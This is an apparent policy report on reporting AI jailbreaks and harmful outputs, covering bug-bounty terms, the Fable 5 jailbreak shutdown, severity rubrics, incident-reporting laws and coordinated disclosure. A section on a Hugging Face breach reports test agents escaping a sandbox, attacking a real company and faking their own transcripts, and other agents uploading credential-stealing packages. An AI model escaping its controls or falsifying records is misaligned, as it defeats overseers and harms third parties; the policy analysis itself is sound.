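When Anthropic finds flaws in other organizations' software, it aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, with an exception for compelling security reasons. Its biology bounty gives participants no date for public disclosure. A longer embargo is reasonable for jailbreaks, because a new filter usually stops a jailbreak less completely than a patch closes a software hole, but this doesn't justify an indefinite embargo.

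Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an agreement just to tell an organization what is wrong with it. Some potential testers seem to agree. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical reactions on Hacker News to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 program, including one from a user who worked in the area but thought the agreement was too much to ask. A few forum comments can't show how many qualified people stay away, and those who sign can't say much publicly about their experience.

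Anthropic's cyber program makes it harder to argue that lifelong secrecy is necessary. Cyber jailbreaks can also be dangerous, yet Anthropic accepts reports without requiring people to sign anything and lets them publish later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the US government's action against Fable 5, and the timing supports this explanation. Another possible reason is that security researchers are used to publishing their findings and might have ignored a program that prevented it.

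### How the Fable 5 jailbreak reached the White House

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. The model has the same underlying system as Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic.

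Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told the government about the finding. Two people familiar with Amazon said he mentioned it on June 11, during a previously scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' models.

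Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the contact sound less accidental. Its sources said Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies called between then and Friday morning. Fortune (2026) noted it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. Politico had quoted an unnamed source as saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback. If it had, Amazon may have been answering that request when it told officials about the jailbreak.

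Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

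Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, that the government had given it only verbal evidence, although the company had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. Anthropic said the jailbreak had identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official also blamed Anthropic's poor communication. These accounts are compatible with Anthropic's, since its staff could have read the report, tested the technique and honestly concluded that it was minor, while officials took that conclusion as a refusal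 to act.

Anthropic published more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) when the government lifted the controls on June 30. It reports that less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Moussouris, whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders normally ask.

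Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But the new filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

An ordinary red-teamer could not have reported the jailbreak the way Amazon did. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and hosted its models, and its chief executive could speak to a member of the cabinet. The open cyber program didn't exist yet. Even if the promise to acknowledge reports within three business days had covered jailbreaks, someone who reported one on release day might have waited until June 12, and the model was offline by that night.

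The government's involvement probably led to a faster fix than the report alone would have, since Anthropic thought the problem was minor. But it also cut off every user for more than two weeks over a finding whose severity the two sides still disputed, with no agreed way to settle the dispute.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic's biology program pays on a sliding scale according to an internal rubric, at the company's "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI sets its own biosafety challenge and decides what to pay for partial success. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate the severity of reported problems, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. They want companies to publish their rubrics and offer appeals to an independent expert.

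A company knows its own safeguards best, and attackers might learn from a very detailed public biology rubric which answers are most useful. That risk could limit what the rubric contains, but an outside expert could still review a disputed grade in private.

The Fable 5 dispute led to a more open method for cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic has published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates jailbreaks from CJS-0, which is only informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The rating combines scores for four things:

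- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack the jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero here.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
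- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets zero.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. The final level can be higher, for example if no fix is possible soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. It cannot be lower, which makes it harder for a developer to play down a finding after scoring it, but the developer can still choose low scores at the start. Anthropic does not describe an appeals process in the draft.

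Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it just before then, when no other tool could, would have greatly increased what attackers could do. The same behavior today gets CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the vulnerability, so the model gives attackers nothing new.

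Amazon's finding would probably also get CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right, since other models could do everything the report demonstrated. Officials who disagreed could challenge that specific claim by showing that the comparison models failed on some of the vulnerabilities, or that the technique also worked on harder ones. In June, by contrast, the two sides argued about whether a "narrow" jailbreak was dangerous without having agreed on what to measure.

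When capability gain is measured this way, one company's release of a powerful model with weak safeguards makes the same jailbreak count as less severe for every other company, because attackers can already get the capability elsewhere. Each developer could then correctly give its own jailbreak a low rating while the overall danger increased. The method makes sense for deciding which flaws a company should fix first, but it is a poor measure of whether the industry as a whole is safe enough.

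The discoverability score also lowers a jailbreak's rating, and perhaps its priority, when the reporter keeps it secret as the companies ask, and raises the rating when the reporter publishes it. A company that responds slowly to low-rated reports would therefore give a frustrated researcher another reason to publish, so it shouldn't delay a report just because it is confidential.

Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also creating a team to watch its key submission channels around the clock, but it has not said whether these include the two mailboxes. The framework does not cover biology or offensive pictures, so it does not help someone in Jones's position.

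*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes giving more of the grading to the government. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks and test them on models from across the industry. They would also consider whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or throughout a long task that an agent carries out.

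Government testers would have less reason than a developer to protect a product's reputation, and they could check whether other companies' products had the same weakness. But they might not be neutral either. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each grade would be as important for the government as for a company.

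### Legal risks for the tester

Testing a model for harmful outputs can break the developer's terms of use, even when the tester plans to report everything. A safe harbor is meant to protect the tester, but it may not cover jailbreaks if the company excludes them from its disclosure program. Anthropic invites reports of jailbreaks and offers legal protection for research that follows its disclosure policy, but that policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. The company also reserves the right to decide whether the researcher acted in good faith.

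Anthropic would gain little by suing someone who reported a jailbreak at its invitation. The person is more likely to lose their account, which Anthropic's safe harbor doesn't rule out because it covers only legal action. OpenAI is clearer that its safe harbor covers research on model behavior.

The researchers who signed the open letter of March 2024, published shortly before Jones wrote to the FTC, asked companies for both a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. The technical one matters because a tester who loses access can't check whether a fix worked.

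The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. In October 2024, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on generative AI from this restriction. The office thought that most of the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their platforms, not from this part of the law. The decision left researchers dependent on each company's permission, though it didn't make red-teaming illegal.

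HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounties, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. It covers good-faith testing of AI systems at companies that adopt it. The safe harbor field is blank in HackerOne's record of the May 2026 rules for Anthropic's public security bounty. A blank field doesn't show whether Anthropic has adopted the safe harbor, so a researcher should ask before relying on it.

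No company can offer a safe harbor from criminal law. US federal law prohibits knowingly possessing sexual images of children, including computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and it has no general exception for people testing AI. Deliberately trying to produce such an image, or saving one as evidence, could therefore be a crime even if the company has welcomed the research. Someone who gets one by accident should stop testing, avoid copying it or attaching it to a report, and seek legal advice. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a US tip line for such material.

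## Incident reports required by law, 2025 to 2026

AI companies can choose whether to accept outside reports of harmful outputs, but some laws require them to report the most serious incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly with disasters in mind, and none of them requires a company to respond to an outsider who has found a flaw.

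| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | What an outsider can do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Serious incident | EU AI Office, without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Report to developers that signed the Code | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident probably caused by the system | National authority, 2 to 15 days | Complain to the authority about a breach of the Act | December 2027 or August 2028 |
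| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Use the state's reporting portal | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Same definition as California | The state, 72 hours | No channel under the act until it takes effect | January 2027 |
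| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Same definition as California | State emergency agency and Attorney General, 72 hours, or 24 if the risk is imminent | No channel under the act until it takes effect | January 2027, with most duties expected by 2028 |

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained component, while a system is the finished setup that people use. The model developer is responsible for the model, and the product company is usually responsible for the system.

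Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the developer must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for models. The Commission has published a form for these reports and does not treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing.

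An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have widely criticized these terms as vague.

Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must give users, third parties and companies that build on their models clear channels for reporting incidents. They must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases. The first report to the authorities is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates follow every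 four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. An outside red-teamer can therefore expect a signatory to have a channel for reporting serious incidents, but the four-weekly updates go to the regulator rather than to the person who reported the incident.

Article 73 places a similar duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system for harmful patterns as one aim. A provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for software developers, gives the deadlines as 15 days in most cases, 10 days after a death and two days for the most severe or widespread incidents.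 According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later, and after reporting must investigate and take corrective action.

Providers were supposed to start reporting incidents in August 2026, but the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems shortly before then. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

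One of the postponed rules is similar to a requirement to forward reports. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting* cites Article 26(5), under which a company that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if no one has been hurt. The provider here is the product company, and the rule doesn't require it to pass the warning to whoever trained the model.

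Article 53 also requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them up-to-date documentation that lets them understand what the model can and can't do. Some open-source models are exempt. If OpenAI knew that a model tended to sexualize women in ordinary scenes, a product company could reasonably argue that the documentation should mention it. But updating documentation is different from sending an urgent warning, and Article 53 sets no deadline for telling customers about a newly reported flaw.

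The Act creates two rights to complain. Article 85 lets any person or organization with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't require it to give the person a decision. Article 89 lets a company that builds on a general-purpose model complain that the model's developer has broken the rules. The complaint must explain the facts and identify the provisions at issue. An app maker could use this right if the developer didn't disclose a known limitation, although it might hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. Both articles concern breaches of the Act, so a harmful picture is useful as evidence but isn't enough by itself.

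### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face the act's penalty for failing to do so, up to $1 million per violation. Only the state Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

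The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
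- The developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

In California, members of the public as well as developers can confidentially report critical safety incidents through a portal run by the Office of Emergency Services and described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. The reporter has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which may be difficult for an outsider who can't see the company's systems.

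A less noticed part of SB 53 could help more people. It requires frontier developers to publish a way for people to contact them whenever they release a new frontier model, though the act does not require them to reply.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the condition that the legislature amend it. *The new frontier*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reports that the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the act closely into line with California's. The main difference for reporting is New York's shorter deadline, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes as 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. New York can also fine a developer up to $3 million for repeat violations and lets regulators write detailed rules. The act takes effect on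 January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 adds mandatory independent audits. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says reports go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed it, expected most of the practical duties to begin by 2028.

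A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would override all three state laws' rules on incident reporting, audits and transparency, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post warns that if a court struck down the bill's own transparency requirements, its ban on state rules could remain in force.

### The car-accident picture under each law

Suppose in late 2026 a user types "car accident" into an app that runs on another company's model and gets a picture of a woman in her underwear beside the wreck. The woman is not a real person, and nobody is physically hurt.

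Article 55 requires the model developer, not the product company, to report incidents. The duty depends first on the model's size, and a specialized image generator may be too small. If the model is large enough, only the fundamental rights part of the definition of a reportable incident could plausibly apply. A sexualized picture of an invented woman is a weak case under that part. A fake explicit picture of a real person, or evidence that a product systematically discriminated against women, would be a stronger one.

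Article 73 doesn't apply to either company. An image generator for the general public isn't ordinarily a high-risk system, and the reporting duty hasn't started yet.

Neither company would have to report under the California, New York or Illinois law, since the picture fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident. These laws usually wouldn't cover the product company. Even if it also trains frontier models, as Microsoft or Google might, SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", not models it licenses from someone else.

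A much more dangerous flaw can also fall outside these duties if someone finds it before anyone uses it. Suppose an outsider sends a developer a universal jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon, as Barton-Cooper says he did with xAI in October 2025. Nobody has died or been injured, no catastrophic risk has come true, and the model hasn't deceived its developer, so SB 53, which was not yet in force at the time, would not require a report today. The EU definition covers only incidents that led to one of the listed harms, so it would normally exclude a jailbreak that an honest tester reports.

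The state could learn of such a jailbreak indirectly through SB 53. Normally every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If a developer studied the jailbreak in such an assessment, it might appear in the summary. But the developer mostly decides what to assess, and the act does not require it to assess an outsider's report.

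### What the FTC can do with a complaint

Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), which closely follows an announcement by California's governor, states that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. An important exception is that online service providers must report apparent sexual images of children to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about them, whether a camera or an AI model produced them. Otherwise, someone who wants a federal authority to look at a harmful output has to complain, as Jones did in his 2024 letter to the FTC.

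The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It collects complaints in a database that other law enforcement agencies can search, and uses them to find patterns and choose whom to investigate, but it doesn't settle individual complaints. If it opens an investigation, it can demand documents and testimony, sue the company, or negotiate an order that binds the company for years. It can also order companies to provide information for a study of their industry. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation unless the company has broken a specific rule, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an order.

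A deception complaint needs evidence that the company misled people about something that mattered to them. For Copilot Designer, Jones's strongest evidence was probably the "E for Everyone" rating and the advertising, since he said Microsoft knew that harmless requests could produce sexual and violent images. An unfairness complaint needs evidence of a substantial injury that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits didn't outweigh. The user who typed "car accident" could hardly have avoided the picture, but showing that it caused substantial injury would be harder.

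The FTC doesn't have to investigate a complaint or tell the person who filed it what it decided. Its investigations are usually confidential, so a long silence may mean either that nobody is looking at the complaint or that lawyers are working on it.

### The Hugging Face breach

A far more serious event tested the reporting laws in July 2026. On July 16 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet, and had turned off its usual filters for dangerous cyber activity. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then attacked Hugging Face for information that would help them in the test.

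Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this under the state laws. They considered all three, although only California's was in force at the time. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require physical injury or enormous damage, and the breach caused neither. That left deception by a model, which has three requirements:

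1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents did bypass restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena noted that they might simply have used every available means to finish the task. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.
2. This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behavior. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, but apparently not whether the models would break out and attack a real company, so the breach probably meets this requirement.
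3. The incident demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest to show, because a break-in with limited financial damage is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

Later evidence somewhat strengthens the case for a duty to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved joined the attack, and that some successfully faked their own transcripts. Faking a record that the developer relies on looks much more like deception than escaping a sandbox does. The third requirement is still open to argument. SB 53 lists an autonomous cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe, but a lawyer for the developer could reasonably answer that this attack came nowhere near the required scale.

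SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and public data doesn't show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the breach exceeded that threshold. A smaller model could do the same damage without creating any duty to report.

Even if the duty had applied, the state would have learned little. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. SB 53 doesn't authorize the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The office may share reports with the governor, the legislature, other appropriate state agencies and the federal government, but the act doesn't provide for warning other developers whose models might have the same problem.

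OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, though it isn't clear that it had to. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to property, which lawyers generally take to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither document binds a court. The Act also generally covers only models that a company has placed on the EU market, and the main model in the attack wasn't intended for release. The AI Office has a stronger case that the Act covers a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI released it publicly on July 9, while the incident was under way.

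OpenAI apparently did not treat every such event as reportable. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The institute writes that OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office, and that the company hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The difference may be due to the legal uncertainty or to OpenAI's own judgment about which events were worth disclosing.

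The breach has already changed the debate in California. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of extending mandatory reports to loss-of-control incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting proposals on November 18. The proposals, which aren't law yet, include wider incident reporting and power for the state to order a dangerous model shut down.

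The Institute for Law & AI wants California to define incidents by observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also wants the state to require reports of near misses. These rules would much more reliably cover another breach like the Hugging Face one. They still wouldn't normally cover the car-accident picture, because almost all of the proposed categories concern catastrophic dangers.

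### The case for narrow duties

Lawmakers could close these gaps by requiring companies to report every harmful output, but the few reports of real danger would be easy to miss among the rest. Jones said the Copilot team received more than 1,000 complaints a day. If that is right and Microsoft had to report each one, this product alone would generate at least 365,000 reports a year. At 10 minutes each, reading them would take about 60,800 hours, or the work of roughly 30 full-time employees.

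Reporting also takes time from the people fixing the problem. A developer with three days to describe an incident may have its best engineers writing to a regulator while users are still exposed. Companies might even look less hard for flaws if everything they found created more paperwork. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge these drawbacks and suggest that companies send a bare notice at first in urgent cases, provide the details after dealing with the incident, and report less serious events in periodic summaries.

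Reports could also leak, including descriptions of jailbreaks that still work. California's legislature found that publishing incident reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and exempted them from the state's public records law. The exemption protects the details but also prevents an outside reporter from checking what a company told the state. The public will get only an annual summary without names, starting in 2027.

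Companies also worry about lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued for focusing on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, and warned that reports could lead to litigation. A representative of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, replied that participating in a reporting system gives a company evidence that it acted reasonably. Both effects are plausible, because a report would help a company in court if it fixed the problem promptly, and would help the plaintiff if the company did nothing for months.

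There is also a political argument for narrow laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the states' more demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

These are good reasons not to require a report to a government office within 72 hours for every bad picture, but much weaker reasons to exclude a sandbox escape or a working chemical-weapons jailbreak. Such events are rare, and a short confidential notice places little burden on the company. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that the less a report requires of the company, the wider the range of events the law can reasonably cover.

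### Who is protected

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning a frontier developer's employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for disclosing information, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe the information shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. This covers disclosures made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem, but not those made to journalists or other AI companies.

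Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on the investigation. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees in the state who report legal violations.

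SB 53 would have done little for Jones, even if it had existed in 2024 and applied to him. He tested image generators outside his job, the pictures were unrelated to catastrophic risk, and he published his letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn.

SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to covered employees, which excludes contractors. The legislature considered protecting contractors in a July 2025 draft, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) examined. Illinois's SB 315 also protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

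The EU protects more people. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, self-employed workers, volunteers and suppliers' staff if they learned of the violation through their work, so a second-party tester with a contract would probably qualify. It generally entitles the people it covers to an acknowledgment within seven days and feedback within three months.

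These laws mostly don't protect outside red-teamers, because they have no working relationship with the company. California lets them report a critical safety incident confidentially, but SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from closing their accounts or suing them for breaking its terms of use, and it doesn't release them from a bounty's non-disclosure agreement. A covered employee can take a dangerous finding to the Attorney General whatever her contract says, but an outside researcher who signed such an agreement would need the company's permission or a court to set the agreement aside.

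## Getting one report to every company affected

Even an outside red-teamer who hasn't signed a non-disclosure agreement may struggle to notify every company affected by a flaw. In software, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can help by coordinating disclosure to several vendors at once, which is called multi-party disclosure. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes guidelines for such cases.

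Without this kind of coordination, companies often miss what their competitors have already fixed. *Déjà Vu* (2020), a study of Mozilla's encryption software, describes several examples. In 2011 Brumley and Tuveri described a weakness in OpenSSL, another encryption library, that let an attacker steal a server's secret key. Researchers later found the same weakness in many other products, which led to at least seven new entries in CVE, the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. A flaw in how web software handled proxy settings led to more than 14 entries across different vendors. *Déjà Vu* attributes these repeats to vendors not following experts' advice and not noticing what their rivals were doing about security.

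### The Trojan Source disclosure

A case from 2021 allows a rough comparison between ordinary software companies and AI companies. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University found a weakness they called Trojan Source. Hidden characters could make source code look harmless to a human reviewer but work differently once it went through a compiler, the program that turns code into working software. A related weakness, Bad Characters, caused errors in AI language systems, such as translation tools and filters for toxic comments.

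Before publishing, the researchers told 19 suppliers of programming tools and four suppliers of large language-processing systems, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes a 99-day coordinated disclosure of Trojan Source that produced patches for dozens of compilers, code editors and code repositories. Most of the affected development teams acted, though some needed prodding. Among the AI suppliers, only Google had done anything by the time the researchers gave a talk about the results in 2022, though they later heard that Microsoft was working on a fix.

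Four AI suppliers are too few to support a general conclusion, and the two weaknesses caused different kinds of harm. But the same research group reported both, so differences in report quality probably don't explain the gap. The blog suggests that large models are slower and more expensive to rebuild and test, that data scientists have a different culture from programmers, and that the press pays less attention to attacks on AI.

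Reporting was also hard work. In *Talking Trojan*, Boucher and Anderson (2022) compared how organizations responded, including those that managed their own response and those that outsourced it. In Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the paper, they complain that one vendor wants a web form, another uses an outside bounty platform and a third prefers email, while governments offer help through yet another platform. Many open-source projects had no way to handle a report under embargo.

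The companies' deadlines can also conflict. With 19 suppliers, 171 pairs might disagree about when to publish (19 × 18 ÷ 2), and a single early announcement ends the embargo for everyone. A coordinator needs only 19 conversations, one with each supplier. Light Blue Touchpaper also warns of a potentially dangerous clash of incentives between bounty programs and platforms for multi-vendor disclosure. This seems plausible because a company that pays for a report may want to keep it private, while a coordinator needs to share it.

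Companies can also disagree about whether there is a flaw. In *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023), researchers warned Dutch municipalities about a security weakness. An IT manager at one municipality tested its other suppliers and found the same weakness at TOPdesk, whose software many government bodies used. TOPdesk closed the researchers' ticket the next morning as "working as intended". When the researchers pressed, TOPdesk agreed to look into it but still considered the weakness the users' responsibility. TOPdesk had a blocklist that customers could ask to join, so telling customers was useful even while the supplier denied that anything was wrong. A model developer might similarly regard an offensive output as expected behavior that product companies should filter, which is a good reason to tell both.

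### Adapting disclosure to AI flaws

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed extending the software disclosure process to flaws in machine learning models that aren't security vulnerabilities. They argued that the impact of such flaws is hard to evaluate and that the existing disclosure system had no precedent for them.

Organizers tested the idea with hundreds of red-teamers at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference in August 2024. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received documents describing what the model was for and what it was supposed to do. They used a dedicated platform to prepare reports with enough statistical evidence to support their claims. An independent panel settled disputes.

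Under this arrangement, participants knew what standard to judge the model against, and the vendor didn't have the final say on whether they were right. Outsiders usually lack both advantages. The trial is good evidence that outsiders can produce such reports and that a panel can judge them. But because everyone had agreed to the rules beforehand, it is weak evidence that companies would cooperate with an unexpected report or share it with their rivals.

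*Building Trust* (2024) proposed a neutral body that would track AI safety hazards and give each one a number, as the CVE catalog does for software vulnerabilities. Companies could then tell whether two reports described the same hazard. The reporter would work with the model provider to analyze the problem before the body assigned a number. The proposal doesn't make clear what happens if the provider denies that the hazard exists. If the body needed the provider's agreement, the provider could prevent a hazard from getting a number by disputing it.

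CERT/CC has begun to handle AI vulnerabilities through its ordinary process, and its staff published lessons from those cases in 2024. A CERT/CC researcher had earlier designed Vultron, a protocol that formally describes the stages of a disclosure involving several vendors and coordinators. Longpre and colleagues cite both the lessons and the protocol, but conclude that people who report AI flaws still use the established coordinators too little. Many AI researchers they spoke to had barely heard of these coordinators.

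### What the survey of reporting systems found

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that lets people send one report to many recipients. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run four of these for their own products, and the other eight cover any company's AI.

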